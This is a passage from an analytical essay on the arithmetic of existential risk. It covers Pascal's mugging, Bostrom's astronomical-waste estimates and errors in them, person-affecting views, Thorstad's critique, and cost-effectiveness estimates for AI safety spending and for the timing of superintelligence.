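The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel responded to Beckstead and Thomas by rejecting the demand for a single theory. In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks When Values are Huge* (2024), he argues that people can put decision theory aside when it leads to paradox, as humans have managed without it for most of their history. This advice is reasonable in the thought experiments about the devil and the mugger, but it is harder to accept for someone who has used decision theory to argue that a small chance of a vast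 future outweighs nearly everything else, because that argument also depends on huge values.

### A penalty on influence

Yudkowsky preferred to solve the problem by changing the probabilities rather than the value of lives. In *Pascal’s Muggle* (2013) he developed a suggestion by Robin Hanson. If the fate of *X* people depends on one person's decision, then only about one person in *X* can be the one who decides. Before seeing any evidence, you should therefore put the chance that you are that person at about 1/*X*. A mugger who names a larger number makes his story less likely by the same factor, so the expected gain stays at about one life.

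This can leave you unable to respond to strong evidence. Suppose the mugger promises to save a googolplex people, and when you refuse, he tears open the sky and shows you the machine that would do it. You started by giving his claim a probability of one in a googolplex, and no experience that fits into a human brain is strong enough to overcome that. It would always be more likely that your neurons had rearranged themselves by accident, so you would still refuse. Yudkowsky called such a person Pascal's Muggle, after the people in the Harry Potter books who have no magic. The same person would have to reject a well-tested theory of physics if it implied that our descendants could number a googolplex.

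He then noticed a partial solution. If the hole in the sky is a billion times more likely when the mugger is honest than when he isn't, it raises the chance that he is honest from 1/*X* to 10^9/*X*. With *X* lives at stake, paying the five dollars then saves a billion lives in expectation, so you pay. Your decision now depends on the evidence the mugger gives you, not on the number he names. But you would pay while still practically certain that it did no good, which Yudkowsky found "a bit suspicious". He thought he would instead decide that his original probability had been wrong. He admitted that this was logically incoherent, but defended it by saying that nobody has the computing power to work out all their beliefs in advance.

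The penalty is also not enough by itself. If the chance is exactly 1/*X*, paying the mugger five dollars saves one life on average. Someone could instead offer him a penny to save only a 500th as many people. That smaller claim is 500 times as likely, so a penny would also save one life on average. To prevent this, Yudkowsky kept the ordinary penalty for complicated hypotheses as well.

The penalty makes little difference for smaller numbers. Yudkowsky supposed that the reachable universe could support around 10^80 centuries of life, and that its fate depends on the hundred billion or so humans who have lived so far. Under the penalty, the probability that anyone would find themselves among those humans is about 1 in 10^68. But 226 bits of evidence are enough to overcome that, and by his estimate the eyes send the brain about a million bits a second, so looking around the room is enough,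 provided you take what you see at face value and don't suspect that you are in a simulation. On this account, a person can dismiss the mugger and still believe that the future of the galaxies depends on people alive now.

Yudkowsky described the proposal as "both recent and weak even by my standards" and thought somebody might find a flaw within the hour. He first called the problem semi-open, then edited the post to call it wide-open. More than five years after telling people to shut up and multiply, he still had no rule he fully trusted for the tiniest probabilities.

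## How multiplication put extinction above other causes

The last premise is that extinction would mean the loss of vastly more lives than anything else, and that people can lower its probability. Most later writers start from a comparison that Derek Parfit made in 1984 and that Bostrom quotes in his 2013 paper. Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He said most people think the greater difference is between peace and the first war, but he thought the difference between the two wars was "very much greater". The Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years, and civilization is only a few thousand years old. If the whole possible history of civilization were a day long, he wrote, only a fraction of a second would have passed so far.

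With eight billion people alive, the first war would kill 7.92 billion and the second would kill 80 million more. Someone who counts only people alive today, and multiplies correctly, will find the difference between peace and the first war 99 times as large as the difference between the two wars. So the popular answer may come from leaving out people who haven't been born, rather than from neglecting numbers.

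### What people think about extinction

In *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (2008), Yudkowsky wrote that very large disasters, such as 500 million deaths and especially the extinction of the whole species, also seem to trigger a "different mode of thinking". People who would never dream of hurting a child hear about an existential risk and say that maybe humanity doesn't deserve to survive. He offered this as an observation from conversation, not an experimental result. He had a draft of the chapter by August 2006, more than eight months before he posted *Scope Insensitivity*.

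Schubert (2018) pointed out in *Psychology of existential risk*, a talk to effective altruists, that Parfit had made a psychological claim about most people as well as an ethical claim of his own. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) later tested the psychological claim in *The psychology of existential risk*, with experiments on 2,507 people from the British public, the American public and British universities. They slightly changed Parfit's question, comparing extinction with a catastrophe that left enough survivors for humanity to recover. People agreed that humanity should prevent extinction, but they generally didn't find it uniquely bad.

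More participants judged extinction to be uniquely bad when the question was about an animal species, when extinction caused less direct harm, or when the researchers prompted them to consider the long-term consequences. Schubert and his colleagues concluded that people focus on the immediate death and suffering. This seems right, though a prompt about long-term consequences also gives people a hint about what the researchers think is important.

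Schubert and colleagues also found that people did consider extinction uniquely bad if it meant losing a utopian future. This finding supports Parfit's answer only for people who expect the future to go well. Someone who expects a billion years of misery has no reason to see the last 80 million deaths as the worst part of the war.

The results in the paper by Schubert and colleagues are compatible with another survey, in which most people said future generations matter as much as the present one, though a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum said the two seemed to contradict each other. A person can think it's just as bad to poison someone in 2500 as to poison someone today, and still see no loss if nobody is alive in 2500.

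### The future in numbers

In "Astronomical Waste", Bostrom estimated how many lives the future could hold. He considered the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, and assumed that it has about 10^13 stars. A very advanced civilization might get 10^42 computer operations a second from the energy of each star. He estimated that a human brain performs about 10^17 operations a second. If computers can run conscious minds, the supercluster could therefore support

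10^13 × 10^42 ÷ 10^17 = 10^38

minds at once. If each mind lives for a hundred years, every century of delay in settling the supercluster costs 10^38 lives, or about 3 × 10^28 lives a second. For readers who doubt that computers can be conscious, he also imagined ten billion ordinary people around each star, which gives a population of 10^23.

Bostrom took this argument as a reason to prioritize reducing existential risk over settling space quickly. Stars last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades wastes only a tiny fraction of what they could support, while extinction wastes all of it. If the stars remain usable for a billion years, lowering existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of 10 million years. He concluded that, for a utilitarian, maximizing expected well-being amounts to minimizing existential risk.

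LessWrong's page on astronomical waste notes that the argument holds in particular for theories that treat value as strictly proportional to the number of lives. If value instead rose with the logarithm of that number, 10^52 lives would be worth only about five times as much as ten billion.

In 2013, Bostrom explicitly assumed that lives usually have positive value, that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that a life's value doesn't depend on when it is lived or whether the person already exists. He then gave three estimates of how many lives are at stake. The last column below shows how many of those lives would be saved, on average, by reducing the risk by one-millionth of a percentage point (10^-8).

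| Assumption about the future | Potential lives | Lives saved on average |
|---|---|---|
| A billion people on Earth for a billion years | 10^16 | 10^8 |
| Biological humans across the reachable universe | 10^32 | 10^24 |
| Minds running on computers | 10^52 | 10^44 |

Bostrom gives the last two figures as 10^34 and 10^54 years of life, which the table converts to lives by dividing by a lifespan of 100 years. Even the first row implies that an imperceptible reduction in risk is worth 100 million lives.

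Nick Bostrom proposed a rule he called maxipok, which is to maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. He described it as a rule of thumb for impersonal altruism and accepted that there are other moral aims. But he thought unselfish effort is so scarce that people should not "fritter it away" on projects that feel good and do much less.

### The missing ten billion

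The best-known sentence in Bostrom's 2013 paper contains a mistake. He gives the figure of 10^52 lives a 1% chance of being correct, and then considers reducing existential risk by "one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point". That is 10^-9 × 10^-9 × 10^-2, or 10^-20, so the expected number of lives saved is

10^52 × 10^-2 × 10^-20 = 10^30.

But he writes that the reduction is worth "a hundred billion times as much as a billion human lives", or 10^11 × 10^9 = 10^20 lives. His own figures give ten billion times that number.

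Another figure in the paper seems to be wrong in the opposite direction. Bostrom treats 10^54 years of simulated life as equivalent to 10^71 computer operations. At 10^17 operations a second, the speed he assumed in 2003, that many operations would run a mind for 10^54 *seconds*. Unless he now thought a brain needed only about three billion operations a second, he probably confused seconds with years. Correcting this would reduce the potential lives from 10^52 to about 3 × 10^44, and the expected number saved to about 3 × 10^22, which is still more than he claimed.

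The journalist Dylan Matthews repeated the hundred billion in a critical article for Vox in 2015, apparently without noticing that it was too small. The mistake is understandable, because nobody can feel the difference between 10^20 lives and 10^30. Yudkowsky would say this is why people have to multiply, but it also makes readers unlikely to notice when someone has multiplied wrongly.

Neither mistake changes Bostrom's conclusion. His estimate could be thirty million times smaller and preventing extinction would still come first, so more careful astronomy won't settle whether he is right. That depends much more on whether the lives of possible people count, and whether anyone can affect their chances of existing.

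### Eight lives for a dollar

Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute applied this kind of reasoning to donations in a talk at the institute's 2009 Singularity Summit. According to the LessWrong essay *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, she estimated that each dollar spent on AI risk research would save eight lives on average. She counted only people already alive, so the estimate didn't depend on settling the galaxy, but it required a very optimistic view of the research. With about seven billion people alive at the time, eight lives per dollar means that a million dollars would lower the chance of extinction by more than a tenth of a percentage point.

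In a conversation that he and colleagues recorded in January 2014, Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, said he had found a LessWrong comment by someone who had donated because of the talk. Salamon had said that she tried different numbers and that all the results came within a factor of ten of each other. By 2014, according to Muehlhauser, she no longer thought the argument was robust. Trying different numbers in the same model is a weak test because it can't reveal what the model leaves out.

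### The far future in conversation

Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky met Karnofsky to find out why he cared less about existential risk than they did. Muehlhauser told him that GiveWell's early investigations covered catastrophes that "knowably don't matter, according to where most of the value is". GiveWell had recommended the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes mosquito nets, but by then considered it temporarily overfunded. Muehlhauser said that if the foundation turned out to be important to the galaxy, it would be because it had helped GiveWell. Yudkowsky agreed, and said of the far future that "all the utility comes from there, at least in my book". Critics understandably complain that such priorities slight people harmed today.

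Yudkowsky equated existential risk with astronomical waste, meaning anything that stops intelligent life from colonizing the galaxy. He set the value of all the future galaxies at one and argued that a disaster with a 90% chance of preventing them is 90 times as bad as one with a 1% chance. Karnofsky accepted the arithmetic but doubted that anyone could tell the two kinds of disaster apart so precisely. Rapid economic and scientific progress has lasted for only a tiny part of human history, and nobody fully understands why it began. A catastrophe that left most people alive might still end that progress permanently.

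Karnofsky also objected to how people had argued with him. When he criticized MIRI's strategy, they would answer "if there's even a chance", and the conversation would end there. Others reasoned that because they had no idea whether something would happen, they had to give it a probability of at least one in a thousand. He called this absurd. One problem is that applying the same rule to 2,000 rival predictions about what will destroy the world first would give probabilities that add up to at least 200%.

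Yudkowsky rejected this reasoning too. He said he had tried to explain what was wrong with it and had asked one prominent supporter to stop making arguments from low probabilities. He also denied that creating a life is as good as saving one, though he thought it was more than a tenth as good. A tenth of 10^52 is still 10^51, so this discount hardly affects the argument.

The two men also agreed that Bostrom's number isn't enough to decide where to give. Karnofsky complained that people treated "Astronomical Waste" as proof that existential risk should come first, although the paper doesn't discuss whether anyone is already working on it. Yudkowsky replied that this conclusion "can't possibly be right", because after enough spending on existential risk, the next dollar should go to something like mosquito nets. When MIRI's latest fundraiser did better than the one for the Center for Applied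 Rationality, a charity that teaches reasoning skills, he had told people that the center could now make better use of their next dollar. He reread Bostrom's paper and still thought it was correct, but he could see why everyone would now wish it had a caveat that charities explicitly devoted to existential risk aren't necessarily the best way to reduce it.

They still disagreed about how much influence a very large number should have. Karnofsky said that if far more lives were at stake under one view of the world than another, and he found the two views about equally plausible, he would give them roughly equal weight. He didn't want a speculative view to win because "the made-up number in it is bigger". Yudkowsky imagined a lottery ticket that pays its buyer a dollar but has a one in 100,000 chance of costing someone else a million dollars. Each ticket does ten dollars of harm on average,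 yet people who ignore the size of unlikely losses will keep buying them.

That is a good objection to ignoring small risks, but Karnofsky only wanted to treat well-supported probabilities differently from guesses, and the odds in Yudkowsky's lottery were known. Yudkowsky also thought that anyone who tells donors to fund deworming instead of a symphony because it does more good is already comparing numbers, and should extend the comparison to the far future. Karnofsky admitted that he couldn't formally justify leaving the far future out, but said the evidence for it hadn't convinced him as the evidence for deworming had.

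### People who may never exist

On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist anyway. The best-known version comes from the philosopher Jan Narveson, who wrote in 1973 that people should favour making people happy but be neutral about making happy people. If this is right, the calculation excludes the 10^52 potential lives. It still counts the deaths of everyone alive, so a one-in-a-million reduction in extinction risk saves 8,000 lives on average. Whether that is a good result depends on the cost, since it would be very good value at a million dollars but poor value at a trillion.

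Yudkowsky replied by asking you to imagine being one of the people in the future galaxy, and whether you would like to have never existed. He found this very persuasive, since he saw no reason why people at different times should matter differently. But the question assumes that the future people exist. A defender of the person-affecting view can agree that those people would be glad to be alive and still say that if they had never existed, nobody would have missed out.

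A better objection concerns lives full of suffering. Most people think it would be wrong to create a child who would be in agony from birth until death, and the obvious reason is that the child's life would be terrible. If a terrible life is a reason not to create someone, it seems odd that a wonderful life is no reason to create someone. Some philosophers accept the difference, but they have to explain it. Parfit also noticed that large policies change who meets whom, and therefore who is born. If a government uses up its country's resources, the people living there 200 years later may be poor, but most of them would not have existed under another policy. A strict person-affecting view then implies that the policy is no worse for them.

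Karnofsky suggested a position between these extremes. He compared the world to a beautiful painting with some dirt on it, where the dirt stands for today's suffering. He would very much like someone to clean off the dirt, but he didn't think a larger painting was better in proportion to its size. He thought a happy civilization with an enormous population might be only three times as valuable as one with seven billion people. He didn't claim to know this, and said that billions of future generations were far outside any situation in which he had tested his moral views.

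Bostrom also gave reasons to prevent extinction that don't depend on creating as many people as possible. He quoted the philosopher Robert Adams, who thinks that people owe some loyalty to the future of humanity as a shared project, including its search for knowledge, its arts and its hopes for a more just society. People may also have a duty to pass on what their ancestors left them. These reasons appeal to many people who find the idea of 10^52 simulated minds repellent. But the reasons don't scale with the number of future people, so they can make extinction a very great loss without making its prevention more important than every other cause.

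### Estimates that are too good to be true

Matthews objected to the probabilities rather than the number of lives. He didn't believe anyone could tell whether giving $1,000 to MIRI would lower the risk from AI by a decimal with 17 zeros or one with more than 60, although the first would make it a brilliant donation and the second a waste of money. In *Stop Adding Zeroes*, Scott Alexander (2015) replied that people who write down so many zeros don't understand how small a probability they are describing. He imagined that a researcher about to start a dangerous AI is sucked up by a tornado, hit by a meteorite and blown up by terrorists, and he added a tied presidential election and two lottery wins. Multiplying rough probabilities for all these events gave him 10^-65. He found it incredible that a donation to MIRI was less likely to help than all these events were to happen together.

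Alexander was right that people shouldn't add zeros until a calculation gives the answer they want. But a donation can also do harm, for example by drawing attention to a dangerous technology. Its net effect is the chance that it helps minus the chance that it makes things worse, and the two could nearly cancel out. So someone could think the net effect is extremely small, or even negative, without believing in an absurd coincidence.

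Karnofsky had made a more careful objection in two posts in 2011. Very effective charities are rare, so a high estimate based on weak evidence is more likely to be a fluke than a discovery. He proposed treating each estimate as a noisy measurement and combining it with what people already know about charities in general. (Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, did some of the calculations.)

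Suppose that charities' effectiveness follows a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of one. If someone estimates a charity's effectiveness as *x*, and the estimate has a standard error of *s*, the adjusted figure is

*x* ÷ (1 + *s*²).

An estimate of 10 with an error of 1 shrinks to 5, but the same estimate with an error of 10 shrinks to about 0.1. If the error always equals the estimate, the adjusted figure rises to 0.5 when the estimate is 1 and then falls. An estimate of 100 shrinks to about 0.01, so a charity that claims to do ten times as much good as another can end up with an adjusted figure a tenth as large.

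The LessWrong essay *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* responded to these posts. It accepts that estimates may need a large adjustment but objects to the bell curve. On that curve, a charity ten standard deviations above average is more than 10^21 times less likely than an average one. Karnofsky's result therefore follows mostly from assuming in advance that such charities practically don't exist. The essay argues that nobody knows this, and that equally confident assumptions would have led to false predictions in the past.

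Its main example is asteroids. An impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs happens about once in 100 million years, so the chance in any century is about one in a million. If the world's population is rounded up to ten billion, eliminating that risk for a century saves, on average, 10,000 lives and one-millionth of the future. Surveys that ruled out an imminent impact cost about $100 million, so each $10,000 saved one life and 10^-10 of the future. International aid saves a life for about $1,000. The surveys are therefore as good as aid if saving the whole future is ten times as important as saving everyone alive. This assumption is modest compared with Bostrom's, and the chance of an impact is based on evidence. The calculation still assumes that people could deflect an asteroid if they found one.

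Salamon's figure is harder to defend in this way. The essay suggests treating such an estimate as either correct or completely wrong. At eight lives per dollar, AI research would do 8,000 times as much good as aid at $1,000 per life, so it would be the better choice if the estimate had more than a 1 in 8,000 chance of being correct. Many people would grant that chance even to an estimate they hardly trusted, but granting it just because 1 in 8,000 sounds small is the "even a chance" reasoning that Karnofsky and Yudkowsky had both rejected.

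### Risks that come back

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, accepts that future lives count and that harms add up. He objects that calculations like Bostrom's overlook the risk of extinction that humanity will face in every later century. Because of that risk, preventing a catastrophe in this century doesn't guarantee that humanity will survive for the next billion years.

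If the risk in each century is *r*, the chance of surviving *N* centuries is (1 − *r*)^*N*. A billion years is ten million centuries. Even to have a 10^-8 chance of lasting that long, humanity needs

(1 − *r*)^10,000,000 = 10^-8,

which gives an *r* of about 1.8 × 10^-6. (Thorstad prints 1.6 × 10^-6.) This is less than two in a million per century, while many of the people who worry most about extinction put the risk in this century at 15% to 20%. So Bostrom's seemingly tiny reduction of one-millionth of a percentage point can require century after century to be about 100,000 times safer than this one. Thorstad calls this the mistake of focusing on cumulative risk.

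If the risk of extinction stays at 20% per century, preventing extinction this century gives humanity about five centuries on average, counting this one. With a billion people alive at a time, that is five billion lives. Multiplying by 10^-8 gives 50 lives, compared with Bostrom's 100 million.

Toby Ord, a philosopher who had estimated the risk at one in six, replied on the Effective Altruism Forum. He argued that the person who lowers the risk today doesn't have to make every later century safe. Bostrom's calculation requires only a small chance, such as one in a million, that later generations will become that safe for other reasons. Some groups of species have been that safe, such as the nautilus family, which has survived for around 500 million years.

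Ord is right about what the calculation requires, but a one-in-a-million chance of lasting safety is too small to support Bostrom's most conservative figure. A one-in-a-million chance of 10^16 lives is worth ten billion lives, so reducing the risk by 10^-8 would save only 100. Ord's own best guess was much higher than one in a million. At 1%, the same reduction would save a million lives. One in a million is plenty if humanity might settle the universe, because the second row of Bostrom's estimates would still give 10^18 lives. Counting only lives on Earth, the result is astronomical only if there is a good chance of lasting safety.

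The second mistake, ignoring background risk, applies to projects that reduce only one kind of danger. Thorstad took a published estimate for a $250 billion programme that would cut the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1% of its current level. The estimate assumed that humanity would otherwise last a million years with ten billion people. If the biological risk is 2% per century, the programme costs about 12 cents for each year of life it saves. If the total risk is 20% per century, the cost rises to $50, because people who survive the pandemic will probably die in another catastrophe soon. If the programme lowers the risk only in this century, the cost is $250. Thorstad's benchmark for the best global health charities is about $100.

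The astronomical argument therefore works best if humanity is in unusual danger now and will be very safe later, as Ord had also pointed out in his book *The Precipice*. If the risk is high and will stay high, preventing one catastrophe gains little time. This is surprising, since people usually argue that extinction deserves attention because the risk is high. Ord thought it more contentious to assume that the danger will last than that it will pass. A commenter asked him why and called this the heart of the disagreement.

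The third mistake Thorstad alleges is assuming that the population will stay near the maximum the Earth or the universe can support. Populations can also shrink, and people in a rich civilization might not want to fill every habitable planet. Ord considered this assumption a reasonable simplification and doubted that adding a chance of permanent decline would change the average much. He denied that any of the three was a mistake, but suggested a different criticism, that the estimates may be right as averages while most of their value comes from very unlikely, very long futures. Anyone uneasy about basing decisions on tiny probabilities can object to that without disputing the estimates.

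### Twenty-five seconds each

Thorstad also lists 2022 papers by Emma Curran and Karri Heikkinen that challenge the case's assumptions about adding up benefits. Limited aggregation poses a difficulty for the case for preventing extinction when each person's claim depends on how likely that person is to benefit, even though it usually allows a rescuer to weigh deaths against deaths.

A project that lowers the risk of extinction by 10^-8 gives each future person at most an extra 10^-8 chance of living. For someone who would live 80 years, this is worth about 25 seconds of life. If $5,000 spent on mosquito nets protects 2,000 people and saves one of them, each person gets a 1 in 2,000 chance of being saved, worth about two weeks of life. Someone who thinks no number of 25-second benefits can outweigh a much larger one can choose the nets, even if 10^52 future people would each get the 25 seconds.

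One reply is to consider what people would gain or lose rather than their chances. If the project succeeds, future people get whole lives, not 25 seconds. But without it they would never have existed, so this reply works only if missing out on existence gives someone a claim, which person-affecting views deny. Another reply is that governments often take precautions that give each person a tiny benefit. A new safety rule might lower everyone's risk of death by one in a hundred million and still save several people in a large country. Refusing to add up such benefits would rule out many sensible rules, a problem that also arose with headaches and speed limits.

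The objection also affects the argument based on people alive today. A one-in-a-million reduction in extinction risk saves 8,000 of them on average but adds only about 20 minutes to the life expectancy of a person with 40 years left. If a project could lower the risk by one percentage point, the same person would gain almost five months. On this view, whether preventing extinction comes first depends on how much a project lowers the risk, and multiplying by a larger future can't make up for a reduction that is too small.

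## Whether the case about AI needs astronomical numbers

Many people who worry about AI think the danger is large and near. If they are right, their case may not need astronomical numbers. About 8.2 billion people are alive, so a measure that lowers the chance of AI killing them all by one percentage point saves 0.01 × 8.2 billion = 82 million lives in expectation, without counting anyone unborn. That is more people than die of all causes in a year. The argument then depends on how likely the catastrophe is and how much anyone can do about it, which hardly mattered when the payoff was 10^52 lives.

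### Small chances and small contributions

Yudkowsky told people to shut up and multiply, but he has also written, about existential risk, "I abjure, refute, and disclaim all forms of Pascalian reasoning". By "Pascalian reasoning" he meant multiplying tiny probabilities by huge payoffs, as in Pascal's mugging. He rejected it on practical grounds, arguing that because AI, biotechnology and nanotechnology are all advancing, anyone working on something with a tiny chance of deciding humanity's fate could probably find something with a much larger chance.

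Yudkowsky argued that the tiny chance of a single donation saving the world should not put donors off, because each extra dollar adds only a tiny probability of success to any large project that either succeeds or fails. He would call it Pascal's wager only if the whole project had a tiny chance of success. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum imagined humanity spending $70 billion on reducing existential risk over 20 years, which would pay for ten million grants of $7,000. He thought the money would be well spent if each grant had a one in ten million chance of letting humanity survive, or even one in a billion. At one in a trillion he would be much more sceptical, since all ten million grants together would then have only a 1 in 100,000 chance of achieving anything.

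The essay *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* also rejects arguments from tiny probabilities. It argues that people can reason about a chance of 1 in 100, and with practice 1 in 10,000, but that they mostly confuse themselves at one in a billion. The essay calls it "very silly" to claim that a one in a sextillion chance of helping septillions of future beings is the most important thing anyone could work on.

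This removes the tiny probabilities but keeps the future lives. Yudkowsky still wanted a happy intergalactic civilization, and he proposed comparing projects by how much they raise the probability of getting one. When both projects aim to prevent extinction, the size of the future multiplies the value of each and cancels out, but it matters when someone compares either project with mosquito nets.

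Whether future people count also matters when the odds of survival look poor. In a LessWrong discussion about whether to carry on, one participant argued that a 1 in 100 chance of survival was far too high for humanity to give up and spend its last years on sudoku and Netflix. He thought a few enjoyable years were negligible beside the long-term future, and said he would accept a year of torture to produce ten planets' worth of thriving civilizations. Another participant would accept the torture to save ten such planets, but thought it unreasonable to do so to create them, because nobody is harmed by not being born. People who count only living people can still give most of their effort to a problem with a 1 in 100 chance of success, but they find it harder to justify giving up everything else.

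### The public case

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly everything, would almost certainly kill everyone if anyone built it soon. They want nations to enforce a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. Their argument doesn't rely on tiny probabilities or unborn people. If a reader gives their claim only a 10% chance of being right and cares only about people alive today, the expected toll is still 820 million deaths.

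Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, agrees with them about the size of the stakes but about almost nothing else. His 2026 essay "The Adolescence of Technology" covers AI systems with goals nobody intended, misuse, the concentration of power, lost jobs and dangers nobody has thought of yet. He expects AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a data center" within a few years, so these are dangers to people alive today. His closing appeal is about "the years in front of us".

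In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström criticizes Amodei for dismissing people like Yudkowsky too easily and for pressing on regardless. Häggström is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he turns 65, and he says he also cares about future generations.

### What a government would pay

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argued in 2023 that governments should spend far more on preventing catastrophes even if they ignore future generations. They started from how governments already value safety. The US Department of Transportation was willing to pay up to $11.8 million for each life a project was expected to save. At that price, a $20 million road project costs each American about 6 cents and lowers their chance of dying by about five in a billion.

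Shulman and Thornley estimated that spending $32 billion a year would raise humanity's chance of surviving the decade by 1 in 200. With about 333 million Americans, that would save 1.67 million American lives in expectation for $320 billion, or roughly $190,000 each. The same spending would protect everyone else in the world at no extra cost. The programme would still pass a cost-benefit test if their estimate were much too optimistic. If it lowered the risk by only 1 in 10,000, each American life saved would cost about $9.6 million.

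The argument depends on weighting outcomes by their probability, but hardly on adding up lives. Each American would pay about $96 a year to raise their chance of surviving the decade by half a percentage point, an average gain of about 73 days of life for someone with 40 years left. Most people would presumably accept that trade for themselves. So people can accept the argument even if they think that a billion tiny benefits can never outweigh a large one, or that harms to different people don't add up.

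But a project can pass this test without being the best use of the money. One reader pointed out that Congress decides most of the transport budget and spends much of it on highways that probably increase deaths. The reader also thought protected bike lanes could save lives for well under $100,000 per life. If that is right, a government that wants to save as many living people as possible should start with the bike lanes.

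### A price for each year of life

In *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, Lewis (2018) made a similar estimate for the whole world. The population was then 7.6 billion, with an average age of 38 and a life expectancy of 70.5, so if everyone had died at once they would have lost about 32.5 years each, or 247 billion years in total. He assumed that the risk of extinction over the century was 1%, spread evenly, which is 1 in 10,000 each year, and that spending $1 billion in a year would cut that year's risk by a hundredth of its size, or about 1 in a million.

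On these inputs, the $1 billion saves about 250,000 years of life. Lewis entered ranges instead of single numbers, which gave averages of 330,000 years saved and $9,200 per year of life. These averages look inconsistent, because $1 billion divided by 330,000 is only about $3,000. He probably averaged the cost per year over many possible cases, including a few in which the money achieves almost nothing and the cost per year is enormous. The $3,000 figure is more relevant to someone who wants to save as many years as possible on average.

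Either figure compares well with what rich countries pay for extra healthcare, but badly with the roughly $100 that Thorstad used as his benchmark for the best global health charities. Lewis thought this was about what one should expect, since it would be suspicious if the cause that looks best when future people count were also best when they don't. He wanted to correct the common belief that reducing existential risk is worthless unless unborn people count.

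Someone replied with an estimate for AI alone. If AI has a 1 in 10 chance of killing everyone within 50 years, and $1 billion of safety research would remove 1% of that risk, the research saves 0.1 × 0.01 × 8 billion = 8 million lives, at $125 each. He compared this with the $3,000 to $7,000 or more it costs the Against Malaria Foundation to save a life. He said he was probably not quite so optimistic, but he still preferred work on AI to work on poverty as a way to help people alive today.

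Lewis and this commenter count the same people and multiply the same way. The commenter's result is far better because he thinks $1 billion lowers the risk by one in a thousand, while Lewis assumed about one in a million. They disagree about AI and research, and moral philosophy can't settle that. Both estimates leave out disasters that kill many people but not everyone. Another reader thought preventing such disasters might be worth more than preventing extinction, because they are much more likely. He or she thought including them could improve Lewis's result tenfold.

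### Guessing the risk

The obvious objection is that people made up these inputs. One of Lewis's readers had worked on a model in which 10,000 researchers working for ten years would lower existential risk by one percentage point, at a cost of about £2 per year of healthy life. He later admitted that this figure was "just pulled from the air" and that the true cost was probably ten to a hundred times higher, or more.

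Surveys of experts are an alternative, but a weak one. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports a survey that Vincent Müller and Bostrom carried out in 2012 and 2013. They asked people to assume that machines would one day match humans at most jobs, and to predict how this would turn out in the long run. On average, respondents gave an 18% chance of an existential catastrophe. The figure was 24% among people from conferences on human-level AI, but 8% among the most-cited AI researchers and 6% among members of a Greek AI association. The conference attendees have presumably thought harder about human-level AI than most, but many attend because they already take it seriously. In Katja Grace and colleagues' much larger 2023 survey, the median AI researcher gave about a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly bad. Both surveys predate today's systems, and nobody can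 check such forecasts against a record of past extinctions.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) considers what follows if sceptics are right that the leading arguments for an AI catastrophe are weaker than they look. Many longtermists, who think that improving the far future is a key moral priority, consider AI the greatest existential risk of this century. Doubts about that risk would therefore make poverty, global health and climate change more attractive causes by comparison.

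These doubts matter much more without the astronomical numbers. At $125 per life, AI research is no longer more cost-effective than mosquito nets if the estimate is about 40 times too optimistic. An error that large is entirely possible, since somebody chose the number because it sounded reasonable. The modest argument does have the advantage that evidence about AI can change its conclusion.

Defenders of the estimates reply that nobody can avoid guessing. A government is betting on whether the risk is low when it decides to slow AI development or let it race ahead, so it might as well use its best guess. This is a good reply to people who want to ignore the risk until someone measures it. But a best guess can be poor, and Karnofsky's point about shrinking weakly supported estimates applies here too.

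### How long to wait for safer AI

Counting future lives matters most to the question of whether to delay superintelligence. Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" argued from the number of potential future lives, but his *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) asks when to launch superintelligence if only the interests of people who already exist count. He points out that 170,000 people die every day, and compares superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease.

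His simplest calculation assumes that people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence goes well, it cures aging, and they can expect to live another 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. Launching it immediately raises life expectancy if the chance of disaster, *x*, satisfies

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which means that *x* is below about 97%. If success would add only 20 years to people's lives, the limit falls to 33%.

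That compares launching now with never launching. People can also wait while researchers make AI safer, but some of them will die in the meantime. About 62 million people die each year, or 0.76% of the population. For living people, a year's delay is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than about three quarters of a percentage point. In 2003 Bostrom calculated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point was worth a delay of 10 million years. By that standard, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than a ten-millionth of a percentage point.

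To find out how long to wait, let *d* be the fraction of the benefit lost with each year of delay, and *s* the fraction by which safety work cuts the risk each year. Waiting is worthwhile as long as *s* times the risk is greater than *d* times the chance of success, so the best moment to launch is roughly when

risk = *d* ÷ (*d* + *s*).

The table assumes that safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year. The waits in the first row are Bostrom's, and the others were calculated with the same method under different assumptions.

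| Who counts, and what waiting costs | Launch when the risk falls to | Wait if the risk starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living people, of whom 2.5% die each year | about 19% | 8 months | 9 years |
| Living people, of whom 0.76% die each year | about 6% | 11 years | 20 years |
| All future people, with a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction from other causes | about 1% | 29 years | 38 years |

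Bostrom's model uses the death rate in the first row, 2.5% a year, because people who die at that constant rate have 40 years left on average. But real people die mostly in old age, and his rate is more than three times the actual one. With the actual rate, the wait when starting from a 20% risk grows from eight months to about 11 years. It would be somewhat shorter if the calculation included the rise in the death rate as people now alive get older. The model therefore makes waiting look considerably worse for living people than it is.

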